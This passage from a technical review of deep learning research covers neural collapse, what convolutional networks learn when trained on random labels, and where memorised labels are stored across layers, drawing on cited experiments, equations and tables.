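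Inputs are also most likely to matter in narrow networks. A small network may learn similar representations for some cat and truck images but not others, depending on what the images look like. An average over a whole class would not reveal this.

Zhu and colleagues did not sort the remaining spread by true class, either. Each random class contains about 500 images from each of the ten original classes, and we can't tell from a small NC1 whether the cats in a random class still lie slightly to one side of the trucks. Yang and colleagues did sort the representations by original class, but in networks they had trained on coarse and fine labels.

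Finally, all the collapse measurements came from training images. Zhu and colleagues themselves caution that their result "concerns only the training data".

### Does collapse extend to new images?

With random labels, collapse onto the correct points cannot extend to new images, because new images have no correct random label. The measure that *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* uses makes the problem precise. For a feature map $f$ and two classes with input distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, it is

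$$V_f(Q_1,Q_2)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_f(Q_1)+\mathrm{Var}_f(Q_2)}{2\,\|\mu_f(Q_1)-\mu_f(Q_2)\|^2},$$

where $\mu_f$ and $\mathrm{Var}_f$ are the mean and variance of the representations. It compares the spread of two classes with the distance between them. On the training images of two random classes, $V_f$ can be close to zero. On new images both classes have the same distribution, so their means coincide, the denominator is zero and $V_f$ is infinite (unless every new image has the same representation).

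This does not contradict the theory in that paper. Its Proposition 1 states that with high probability

$$V_f(P_i,P_j)\le\bigl(V_f(S_i,S_j)+B\bigr)(1+A)^2,$$

where $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the training samples of two classes and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the distributions they came from. $A$ and $B$ depend on how far averages over the training sample differ from averages over the whole distribution, and $A$ also has the distance between the two true means in its denominator. For random labels that distance is zero, so the bound is infinite.

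With true labels, the argument is that $A$ and $B$ usually shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples per class. But the constant of proportionality depends on the size of the network's weights. Zhu and colleagues' experiment had about 5,000 images per class, and the training means of the random classes still ended up far apart even though their true means were identical. Having many examples per class is therefore not enough to keep $A$ and $B$ small if the network has memorised those examples.

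Hui and colleagues tested this with true labels on five image datasets, using ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks. They trained without data augmentation until the loss fell below $10^{-5}$. For the strong form of test collapse, they measured the spread of test representations around each class's test mean. For the weak form, they used a clustering algorithm to find the best set of points, one for each class, and measured the spread around those. Neither spread approached zero for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They then tracked the strong measure on the other datasets and networks, and it never became negligible. Even the training spread didn't always get close to zero, for instance with a VGG network on CIFAR-10.

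When Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, more data reduced the spread on the test set but increased it on the training set. They expect the training spread to reach zero for every dataset size if training could continue forever, so it probably rose because larger datasets take longer to collapse.

The experiments in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* look more favourable to test collapse. Wide ResNets and plain convolutional networks learned between 5 and 60 classes from four image datasets, and $V_f$ decreased during training on both training and test images. But a decrease does not establish collapse, because the spread can fall a long way and then level off, so the curves are compatible with Hui and colleagues' results.

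The same researchers later changed their claim. In *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) say that their earlier analysis relied on assumptions that may be hard to justify in practice. They argue that "weaker notions of clustering" carry over to new samples, rather than the collapse itself. One such notion requires only that each new image be closer to the mean of its own class than to any other class mean, by some margin.

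They give an example of the difference. Suppose the representations of two classes lie on circles of radius $R/2$ around the points $(-R,0)$ and $(R,0)$. Every representation is at distance $R/2$ from its own class mean and at least $3R/2$ from the other, so the nearest mean always gives the right class. But $V_f$ is $1/16$ for every $R$, so the representations have not collapsed. In describing their experiments, Galanti and colleagues still say that collapse generalises, but now "to a certain degree".

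This nearly settles the matter. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, also bound how much the within-class variance of representations, divided by their maximum length, can differ between training data and new data. Up to logarithmic factors, the difference is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ times a term that grows with the network's weights, where $n$ is the number of training examples per class. Under this bound, new images can still keep some spread after the training images have collapsed.

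Sakamoto and Sato also trained a four-layer perceptron on MNIST from unusually large starting weights, which delays generalisation until long after the network has fitted its training set. Early on, the training images of different classes were already separated, while new images remained widely scattered. After 100,000 steps, the training images had collapsed to single points, the new images had also contracted, and test accuracy was 88%. With stronger weight decay, both the collapse and the improvement on new images happened sooner.

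That timing does not establish that collapse causes good generalisation. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) encouraged collapse in some networks and prevented it in others, and found that the two groups generalised equally well. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) identifies one setting in which collapse and good generalisation occur together. When a three-layer network is trained on classes that are linearly separable in the input, within-class collapse approximately occurs and test error vanishes as the training set grows. Random labels violate the separability condition because every random class contains the same mixture of images.

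In ordinary training, the training images often do not collapse fully. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports only moderate collapse on the ImageNet training set and none on the validation set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured NC1 for an image network on two datasets and a language model on two others, all trained for a standard number of steps. It found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four datasets, and the values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

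## What do the early layers learn about images when the labels are random?

Zhu and colleagues' random-label experiment covered only the last layer. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) studied what the first few layers do with the input when the labels are random. They didn't use data augmentation, which would have given the network real information about the images.

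The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A 3 by 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, and its response at each position is the inner product of those weights with the 27 values in the patch beneath it. Patches of photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The patches' principal components are the eigenvectors $v_i$ of their covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$, and the eigenvalue $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along $v_i$. For 5 by 5 patches from CIFAR-10, Maennel and colleagues measured a variance of 12.3 along the first component, 1.45 along the second and about 0.1 along the twelfth.

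### Alignment and its proof

A symmetric matrix $A$ is aligned with a symmetric matrix $B$ if every eigenspace of $B$ lies inside an eigenspace of $A$. When each matrix has distinct eigenvalues, this means they have the same eigenvectors. In general, $A$ can be aligned with $B$ without $B$ being aligned with $A$. For example, the identity matrix is aligned with every symmetric matrix, but only multiples of the identity are aligned with it.

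Networks usually start from random weights with no preferred direction, so the covariance of the weights is a multiple of the identity. Before training, it is therefore aligned with the image covariance, but only trivially, because a multiple of the identity is aligned with every covariance matrix. Training can make the alignment nontrivial by making the weights vary more along some image components than others.

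Maennel and colleagues assume that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_x$, that the initial first-layer weights have no preferred direction, and that the labels are random. Let $w$ be a weight vector picked at random from the first layer after training. They prove that $\mathbb{E}[w]=0$ and that $\Sigma_w=\mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$ is aligned with $\Sigma_x$.

The proof uses symmetry. Let $G$ be any rotation or reflection that leaves the input covariance unchanged, so that $G^\top\Sigma_xG=\Sigma_x$. Suppose we apply $G$ to every input and every initial first-layer weight vector, and change nothing else. The first layer depends on the inputs only through inner products, and $\langle Gw,Gx\rangle=\langle w,x\rangle$, so every activation, the loss and all updates to later layers stay the same. The gradient with respect to each first-layer weight vector $w$ is also multiplied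 by $G$, so after any number of steps the first-layer weights are $G$ times what they would have been.

Applying $G$ to the inputs and initial weights gives a starting point exactly as likely as the original one. Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma_x$ have the same distribution after applying $G$, and so do initial weights with no preferred direction. Because the labels don't depend on the inputs, transforming the inputs doesn't change the labels' distribution either. $G$ therefore doesn't change the distribution of the trained weights.

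We can now choose particular $G$s. With $G=-I$, the mean of the weights must equal its own negative, so it is zero. Next, suppose the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_x$ all differ, and let $G$ reverse $v_i$ while keeping the other eigenvectors fixed. Then

$$v_i^\top\Sigma_wv_j=-\,v_i^\top\Sigma_wv_j=0\quad\text{for every } j\neq i,$$

which makes each $v_i$ an eigenvector of $\Sigma_w$. If several components have the same variance, $G$ can also rotate them into one another, and $\Sigma_w$ must then have a single eigenvalue on all of them.

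The argument fails for informative labels, because reversing one component of the images would usually pair them with the wrong labels. It doesn't depend on the later layers, the number of random classes or the length of training. Maennel and colleagues say that it also covers the optimisers Adam and AdaGrad. However, the standard versions of both optimisers rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately, so rotating the weights doesn't rotate the updates in the same way, and the proof does not apply.

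The proposition describes an average over many training runs, and real patches overlap and aren't Gaussian, so Maennel and colleagues measured the alignment of 256 filters during training on CIFAR-10. With both random and real labels, the filters stayed far better aligned with the image components than with a random set of perpendicular directions. They explain the result for real labels by noting that a 3 by 3 patch is nearly independent of the whole image's label.

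Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found that labels have little effect on how strongly a network's first-layer filters respond along each image component. They compared the profile of these responses in networks trained on true labels with the profile in networks trained on random labels. The correlation between the two was 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on a dataset of faces. The random-label profile had a correlation of at most 0.14 with the profile at initialisation, so the similarity is not due to the filters staying as they were before training.

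When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of deep networks at its random starting values, accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the filters take this form for some reason other than being needed for classification.

### How strongly each component appears in the weights

Alignment fixes the directions of $\Sigma_w$ but not its eigenvalues. Maennel and colleagues describe these with a function that takes the standard deviation of the data along a component to the standard deviation of the weights along it:

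$$f(\sigma_i)=\tau_i=\sqrt{v_i^\top\Sigma_wv_i}.$$

In networks trained on synthetic Gaussian data, $f$ rose and then fell as $\sigma$ increased, although in some settings it only rose or only fell. On CIFAR-10 the curve was similar but rougher. The researchers attributed most of the roughness to correlations between neighbouring patches, because it largely disappeared when they shuffled patches between images.

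They suggest two reasons for the shape, without a formal argument. Gradient descent learns faster along components with more variance, which would explain the rise. The fall may occur because training reduces the weights on the largest components, which would overwhelm the rest of the signal if the weights kept growing with $\sigma$.

A formula that Chowers and Weiss derived makes this more precise for a much simpler network, with one linear convolutional layer, average pooling and a squared-error loss. They assume that the labels are uncorrelated with each component and that different patches in an image are uncorrelated with one another. With small initial weights, after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$,

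$$\tau_i\;\propto\;\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^t}{\sigma_i}.$$

When $\eta t\sigma_i^2$ is small, the numerator is about $\eta t\sigma_i^2$ and $\tau_i$ grows in proportion to $\sigma_i$. When $\eta t\sigma_i^2$ is large, the numerator is about 1 and $\tau_i$ shrinks as $1/\sigma_i$. $\tau_i$ peaks near $\sigma_i^2=1.26/(\eta t)$, so the peak moves towards components of lower variance as training continues. With unlimited training, $\tau_i$ would be proportional to $1/\sigma_i$ for all components, and the filters would whiten the patches, giving every component the same variance in the output.

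Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with real nonlinear networks, choosing $t$ to fit, and found correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. They also made labels that depended on the patches by sorting CIFAR-10 images according to their energy along the fifteenth component. The profile for these labels did not resemble the one for random labels. So labels can shape the first layer if they correlate with patch statistics, but ordinary object labels hardly correlate with them.

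### Does this make later learning faster?

Maennel and colleagues pre-trained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then trained it on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images, with either real labels or new random ones. Between the two stages, they replaced the final classifier with a new one and scaled the weights of every other layer back to their norm at initialisation. They rescaled the weights because training with cross-entropy tends to enlarge them, and larger weights alone can speed up later training.

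When the first stage used five random classes, the pre-trained network learned the second set faster than a network trained from scratch, whether its labels were real or random. However, its final test accuracy on real labels was lower.

To test whether covariance accounts for the gain, they trained a small network with one convolutional layer on random labels, computed the covariance of its filters, and drew new filters from a Gaussian with that covariance. The new filters gave almost exactly the same speed-up as the pre-trained ones.

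Maennel and colleagues then removed the random-label training. In a network with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each, they set the first layer's filters to the 16 largest principal components of the image patches, with weights $\tau_i$ that imitated the rise-then-fall curve. They used the principal components of this layer's output as the second layer's filters, and set the third layer's filters the same way. The table gives test accuracy after training on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with real labels, along with two comparisons they ran.

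| Source of the filters | Steps | No layers set | First layer | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest components | 100 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Random-label pre-training | 100 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Smallest components | 100 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Largest components | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Random-label pre-training | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
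| Smallest components | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

After 100 steps, filters computed without any labels do as well as filters from random-label training. The exact curve for $\tau_i$ matters little. With equal weights on all 16 components, accuracy with three layers set was 0.43.

Some of the difference between the rows may come from how strong a signal reaches the next layer, which equal filter norms don't control for. This is one reason I would not read the first row as proof that the directions alone explain the difference. A filter of length one along the first component of 5 by 5 patches has an output variance of 12.3, roughly 40 to 50 times the average for a filter of length one in a random direction. Filters along the smallest components have almost no output.

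Random-label training also seems to provide something that the computed filters lack. With all three layers set, accuracy on the training images after 1,000 steps was 0.78 with pre-trained filters, 0.68 with computed filters, and 0.58 when training from scratch.

In one of the two sets of ImageNet runs, only ResNet-18 trained faster after pre-training, and it was the only architecture whose weights Maennel and colleagues had not rescaled.

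### When pre-training slows learning down

The same VGG16 learned the second set more slowly than a network trained from scratch when the experiment used 50 random classes, a slightly larger initial scale and a shorter first stage. Maennel and colleagues attribute this to inactive units in the later layers. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. If that happens for every image, the unit receives no gradient and may stay inactive permanently.

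During pre-training, units in the later layers responded to fewer and fewer images. Their activity dropped abruptly at the switch to the new task and stayed low, leaving fewer working units to learn it. In a small network that showed the same slowdown, widening the dense layer from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the harm. The later layers can therefore cancel the benefit of helpful early layers.

In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) propose that units shut down just after a switch to new labels because the output weights are still tuned to the old ones, which creates a gradient that lowers the average input to the hidden units. They trained a small network on 200 random labellings of the same 1,200 CIFAR-10 images, one after another. When they subtracted the average input to each layer and held down the biases, which blocks both routes for this gradient,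 accuracy during the last 20 labellings was 99%, compared with 63% for the subtraction alone.

Their network kept its output layer between tasks, whereas Maennel and colleagues started the second stage with a new classifier, so the explanation may not fully apply there. The number of inactive units is also only a rough measure of lost capacity. In one of Nakatsuka and Kubo's networks, 48.6% of the last hidden layer was inactive on every test input, yet the network learned new tasks as well as one trained from scratch.

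### Pre-training on noise

*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (Yu and Guth, October 2026) reported that pre-training helps even on images that lack the principal components of natural images. It shouldn't help in that case if the benefit comes from the weights picking up those components.

They used a network with six convolutional layers and a linear classifier, and measured how long it took to memorise random labels on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, and they took the epoch where the curve is steepest, $t_0$, as the training time. They then pre-trained the network for different numbers of epochs and measured how much earlier $t_0$ came.

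After a warm-up of about five epochs, each epoch of pre-training on the same images with a different random labelling saved about one epoch of later training. The saving was slightly larger when the two stages used separate halves of the dataset, so it does not depend on seeing the same images again.

They also pre-trained on images in which every pixel was an independent random colour. The number of epochs this saved when later memorising photographs grew over the first few epochs of pre-training, then levelled off. For a while, one epoch on noise saved more than one epoch on photographs.

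Redrawing the random labels after every epoch of pre-training removed the gain, and the network took longer to train than one started from scratch. Redrawing the noise images every epoch only weakened the gain. Yu and Guth suggest that this is because new images don't contradict what the network has just learned, whereas new labels on old images do. But the two experiments also used different kinds of images, so they don't isolate that cause.

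Yu and Guth tested which pre-trained weights produced the gain by keeping one group at a time and resetting all the others. The normalisation layers' parameters accounted for little of it. The final layer and the convolutional layers each accounted for a substantial share, for different reasons.

After 45 epochs on random labels, the norm of the final layer had grown 23.70-fold. Scaling the norm back to its initial size eliminated the final layer's share of the gain. The larger norm probably contributed to the gain because gradients pass through the final weights to reach the earlier layers, and larger weights make those gradients larger.

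Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) independently support this part in *Less Data, Faster Training*. They trained small networks on synthetic tasks, such as computing the product of 6 of 20 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The networks learned faster if they first trained on a small set of examples with random labels. Liu and colleagues proved for a simplified two-layer network that chance correlations in the small set make the second layer grow, which speeds up learning in the first. The inputs have no clusters or preferred directions, so this speed-up cannot come from input structure.

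The convolutional layers had grown only 1.14-fold, and scaling them back made almost no difference to their share of the gain. To test whether covariance carries it, Yu and Guth used the singular value decomposition $W=USV^\top$ of each layer's weights, with one row of $W$ for each of the $n$ units. The covariance is

$$C=\frac1n W^\top W=V\left(\tfrac1n S^2\right)V^\top,$$

which does not involve $U$. They could therefore keep the pre-trained covariance and reset the rest, or do the opposite.

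Because such a swap alters the input to the next layer, Yu and Guth rotated each layer's weights to match. The method comes from *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), which describes a model of trained networks in which the weight covariances fully determine the output. When Yu and Guth kept only the covariance, part of the gain remained. Early in pre-training, this gain was larger than with the full convolutional weights, but it then stopped growing. When they reset the covariance and kept $U$, the gain disappeared.

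### What survives of the alignment explanation

Maennel and colleagues replaced the final layer and rescaled the others, so the growth of the final layer does not undermine the VGG16 result. The noise experiment is the more serious problem. Independent random pixels have nearly the same variance in every direction, so their covariance is close to a multiple of the identity. Only another multiple of the identity is aligned with such a covariance, so the first layer has no image components to learn. Yet pre-training the convolutional weights on noise still sped up later learning, though by less, even with their norms reset. Faster learning therefore does not require matching the components of natural images.

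Alignment isn't sufficient for pre-training to help either. The symmetry proof also applies when the labels change every epoch, because they remain independent of the inputs. Weights trained that way should therefore be aligned on average, but pre-training with such labels gave no gain.

The proposition and the measurements of alignment on real images still stand. The evidence that covariance accounts for part of the gain is now stronger in one respect, because each convolutional layer in Yu and Guth's network feeds a normalisation layer that sets the size of its output. This makes signal strength a less likely explanation there than in the table above. The steady exchange of one epoch for another also appeared only when both stages used photographs. This suggests that the images contribute something that noise cannot, but Yu and Guth tested one architecture on one dataset, and they measured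 how fast it memorised random labels, not how well it classified new images.

The network demonstrably learns the images' second-order statistics, that is, how the values in a patch vary together. The covariance matrix that records these statistics contains no object categories. Maennel and colleagues could compute useful filters from it without knowing which pictures showed cats, and very different collections of pictures can have the same covariance matrix.

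Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, found a similar division in the deeper layers of VGG-type networks. They separated each filter's spatial pattern from the way it combines channels, the feature maps that the previous layer produces. The main spatial patterns were nearly the same for true and random labels, but the channel combinations had a similarity of only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the most one could expect. However, two networks trained on different random labellings had similar channel combinations up to the fifth layer.

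The random-label networks must have got these shared combinations from the images and the training procedure, because their labels had nothing in common. Most of what a network learns from true labels was missing. The channel experiments used data augmentation, which may explain some of the agreement.

Learning these statistics doesn't guarantee a more useful representation. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), representations learned from fully random labels were less informative than those of a network with random features.

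This is compatible with collapse under random labels, because the first layer's filters can depend on the images while the last layer groups the images by label. It only weakly supports the view that inputs determine the final representation, since that view implies that cats and trucks remain distinguishable, and patch statistics alone don't ensure that. To find out how far into the network such distinctions last, one has to probe each layer for the real classes, for instance with nearest neighbours.

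## Which layers store random labels, and can the others still learn useful features?

Anagnostidis and colleagues ran this test on a ResNet-18 that had fitted random CIFAR-10 labels without data augmentation. They probed each layer for the real classes, using a vote among the 20 nearest training images. The network has four stages of convolutional layers, and they call the final stage's output the embedding. The embedding then goes through a projector, a small network with one wide hidden layer followed by the linear classifier. This hidden layer is the last layer in the usual sense.

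The table gives the percentage of test images that the vote classified correctly. Guessing would give 10%.

| Layer | Before training | After fitting random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 36.9 | 34.3 |
| Stage 2 | 36.4 | 33.5 |
| Stage 3 | 36.5 | 30.4 |
| Stage 4 | 36.2 | 14.9 |
| Embedding | 40.2 | 12.4 |
| Projector, hidden layer | 38.4 | 10.5 |
| Output | 24.2 | 10.5 |

The first three stages keep most of what they had, the large drop comes at the fourth, and no layer improves. Maennel and colleagues showed that the early layers adapt to the covariance of image patches, but that doesn't bring images of the same class closer together.

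A linear probe recovers more class information from the embedding than the vote does. It classifies 29.8% of test images correctly after the network is trained on random labels, compared with 43.8% before training. So the distances between images no longer reflect their real classes, but some directions in the embedding still partly separate those classes. Both the probe and the vote are less accurate after training than before.

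### Where a label becomes readable and where the network stores it

Late layers also change the most when only some of the labels are random. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) shuffled a fraction of the labels in CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. They then measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes at each layer. They measured the images with shuffled labels twice, once grouped by the label used in training and once by real class. At the end of training, these images still grouped by real class in the early layers of a VGG-16, but abruptly switched to grouping by training label in the last few convolutional layers.

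Many of the shuffled images passed through a stage in which the network gave them their real class, even though it was training on a different one. Stephenson and colleagues explain this through the gradient. For the weight that connects unit $\beta$ of the last layer to class $k$, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\bigl(\phi_\beta(x_i)-\bar\phi_\beta\bigr),$$

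where $\phi_\beta(x_i)$ is the unit's activation for image $i$, $\bar\phi_\beta$ is its average over all $N$ images and $y_i$ is the training label. If the labels are random, the images in class $k$ have about the same average activation as all the others, and the sum nearly cancels. Correctly labelled images of one class share features, so their contributions add up and drive the first part of training. This explains why memorisation comes late in training. It doesn't explain why it appears in late layers, and vanishing gradients are not the reason, because the early layers still had sizeable gradients while the network was memorising.

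If the late layers store the random labels, returning those layers to their weights from earlier in training should restore the lost test accuracy. Stephenson and colleagues reset only the final convolutional layer of a fully trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch. Test accuracy recovered to more than 90% of its best value during training.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, reached a different conclusion from similar experiments. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label, then reset layers and checked whether the network still assigned those images their wrong labels. Resetting the final layers made little difference. The layers that mattered most varied between architectures and were largely the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

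In a further test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, keeping the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the retraining had not included those images. They concluded that each memorised image depends on a small number of units scattered across many layers.

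The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the layer where a label becomes readable from the weights the network needs to produce it. Suppose a middle layer responds to some peculiarity of a cat photograph mislabelled "truck", and later layers amplify that response until the photograph's representation is close to those of trucks. A probe can then read the wrong label only in the late layers. But resetting and retraining a late layer does not erase the label, because the retrained layer amplifies the same response. Neural collapse makes this especially likely for the final classifier, because once the cat's representation has moved to the mean of the truck representations, a classifier fitted to real trucks will classify it as a truck.

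The experiments still differ because Stephenson and colleagues scored their resets on new images, while Maini and colleagues scored theirs on mislabelled training images, so the scores won't necessarily rise and fall together. The retraining test also can't be repeated with fully random labels, because no correctly labelled images would be left to retrain on.

Random labels can also be predicted from the representations of a network that never trained on them. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a vision transformer, which has no convolutional stages, on the true ImageNet labels. They attached a linear classifier to each layer and trained it to predict a fixed random label for every training image, without passing any gradient back to the network. There were 100,000 possible labels, each shared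 by about 13 images. The classifier on the first layer's output got almost nothing right, but accuracy rose with depth and reached about 70% on the final representation.

Deeper layers therefore make individual images easier for a linear classifier to tell apart, whatever the labels, so we should expect some increase in random-label accuracy with depth in any trained network. The layers that store random labels can also change. When Becker and colleagues penalised the network if the final-layer classifier succeeded, random labels became easier to read from layers 2 to 6.

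The 70% also shows that this network had not collapsed completely. If the roughly 1,300 training images of an ImageNet class all had the same representation, the linear classifier would have to give them all the same random label, which would be right for only a few of them. The network could still have been close to collapse, because a linear classifier can magnify very small differences.

### Sorting by label takes more layers when labels are random

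Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how early in a network the classes become separate. Let $f_i(x)$ be the activations at layer $i$, and assign each training image to the class with the nearest mean at that layer. The effective depth of the network is the lowest layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training set:

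$$\min\Bigl\{\,i:\ \mathrm{err}_S(\hat h_i)\le\epsilon\Bigr\},\qquad \hat h_i(x)=\arg\min_c\,\|f_i(x)-\mu_{i,c}\|,$$

where $\mu_{i,c}$ is the mean of class $c$ at layer $i$ and $\mathrm{err}_S$ is the error rate on the training set $S$. If no layer meets the condition, the effective depth is the full depth of the network.

With true labels, adding layers beyond a certain number hardly changed the effective depth. The extra layers received images that earlier layers had already sorted. Randomising some labels moved the sorting deeper. For a convolutional network with ten hidden layers on CIFAR-10, the effective depth at $\epsilon=0.02$ was 5 with true labels and 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. For a much narrower network of the same depth on MNIST, the effective depth at $\epsilon=0.01$ rose from 5 to 10, the maximum, when only 2% of the labels were random.

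Galanti and colleagues randomised at most 75% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and 10% on MNIST, and they used data augmentation in the CIFAR-10 runs. Their nearest-mean criterion is also weaker than collapse. Still, their results agree with those from the nearest-neighbour probes. Sorting images by an arbitrary label takes more processing, so the network finishes it in a later layer.

The weights change too. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, computed the effective rank of each weight matrix from its singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_R$:

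$$-\sum_{i=1}^{R}p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank is zero if the matrix acts along a single direction, and reaches its maximum of $\log R$ if it acts equally strongly along all $R$ directions. In a perceptron, a VGG and an LSTM (a network for sequences such as speech), the inner layers had a low effective rank after training on true labels and a higher one after training on random labels. The difference was clearest in the perceptron. The LSTM did not fit the random labels perfectly. Yunis suggests that true classes have shared structure that a few directions can capture. Random classes have no such structure, so the network has to use whatever distinguishes one image from another.

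A high-rank weight matrix can still produce low-rank representations if its inputs vary in only a few directions. But *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) reports a related result for the activations of 60 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels. The experimenters approximated each layer's activations using a limited number of non-negative components. In deep layers, this reduced accuracy much more for networks that had memorised random labels.

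These findings are consistent with collapse at the last layer. If ten balanced classes collapse completely, the last-layer representations of the training images vary along nine dimensions, whether the labels are true or random. The extra dimensions that random labels require must therefore be in earlier layers.

### Information imbalance

Probing measures a representation against a chosen set of classes. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar and colleagues instead compared representations with one another, without using any labels. Take $N$ inputs and two representations of them, $A$ and $B$. For each input $i$, rank all the other inputs by their distance from it, giving the nearest rank 0 and the farthest rank $N-2$. The information imbalance from $A$ to $B$ is

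$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N(N-2)}\sum_{i,j:\;r^A_{ij}=0}r^B_{ij}.$$

The sum adds up the ranks in $B$ of only those pairs in which $j$ is the nearest neighbour of $i$ in $A$. If the two representations are unrelated, the average rank is about $(N-2)/2$ and $\Delta$ is about 1. If nearest neighbours in $A$ are also nearest neighbours in $B$, $\Delta$ is 0. With 1,002 inputs and an average rank of 5, $\Delta$ would be 0.01.

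The measure is asymmetric. For example, let $A$ be the positions of towns on a map and $B$ their longitudes alone. Towns that are close on the map have similar longitudes, so $\Delta(A\to B)$ is small. But towns with similar longitudes can be far apart on the map, so $\Delta(B\to A)$ is larger. The more informative representation is the one that predicts the other better, which here is $A$.

Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and four-stage convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using either clean labels or labels that were partly random. As the networks got wider, the imbalance between the hidden representations from clean and noisy labels fell towards zero in both directions. In very wide networks, partial label noise barely changed which images were neighbours in the layer before the output, but it changed the class scores much more. In narrow networks, representations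 from noisy labels were slightly more informative than those from clean labels.

Hidden layers can be robust to label noise simply because training hardly changes them, so this result may not show that they learn real structure in spite of the noise. A hidden layer with enough random units already supports good classification, so a very wide network may need to change it very little. As the MNIST networks and their training sets grew, representations trained on clean labels and untrained random ones could also be predicted from each other almost perfectly.

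Fully random labels made the features worse. Umar and colleagues increased the number of MNIST training images from 4,000 to 40,000 while keeping the ratio of parameters to images fixed at about 5, 20 or 30. At the two higher ratios, and with enough images, the untrained features predicted the random-label features better than the random-label features predicted the untrained ones. A classifier for the real digits was also more accurate on the untrained features, although the difference shrank as the ratio increased. The fall in Anagnostidis and colleagues' embedding from 40.2% to 12.4% is a similar result. However, the MNIST networks have only one hidden layer, which has to do all the sorting by random label, so we can't tell from them whether random labels would also worsen the earlier layers of a deeper network.

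### Random labels with data augmentation

The results change when the network trains on altered copies of each image. Anagnostidis and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 image one fixed random label, and at each step showed the network a new random crop, often mirrored, recoloured or turned grey, with the same label. The network still fit all the random labels on the unaltered images. The table shows how accurately probes on the embedding predict the real classes.

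| Training | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| Random labels | 12.4 | 29.8 |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| True labels | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3 | 92.5 |

They call this benign memorisation, which they define as fitting all the random labels while improving on the untrained network's probe accuracy. It also occurred with a VGG network and on two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, for example, nearest-neighbour accuracy for the ResNet-18 was 16.6% before training, 5.0% after random labels and 42.7% after random labels with augmentation. The 76.2% on CIFAR-10 is more fairly compared with the 91.3% for true labels with augmentation than with the 83.6% for true labels alone.

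Anagnostidis and colleagues also probed every layer twice, once for the real classes and once for the random labels of the training images. Throughout the encoder (everything up to the embedding), real-class accuracy was above its starting level and random-label accuracy stayed near chance. In the projector, real-class accuracy dropped to chance and random-label accuracy became high.

So even with augmentation, the last layer groups images by their random labels, which is consistent with collapse there. Benign memorisation shows that useful features can develop one layer earlier if a later part of the network can memorise the labels. The projector in these experiments had a hidden layer of 65,536 units. When the projector was below a certain size, the network could not learn the task with the computation available, and larger projectors gave better embeddings. Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-18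 had only a linear classifier after the embedding, so the embedding itself had to group images by random label.

### The capacity argument

Augmentation could help simply by making memorisation harder. Anagnostidis and colleagues define a network's capacity as the largest number of inputs for which training can fit every possible labelling within a fixed number of steps. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are below that limit for a ResNet-18, so it can memorise each one separately. Random alterations such as cropping create more distinct inputs than the network can memorise this way. It then has to recognise crops of the same photograph, which reduces the task to learning 50,000 labels again.

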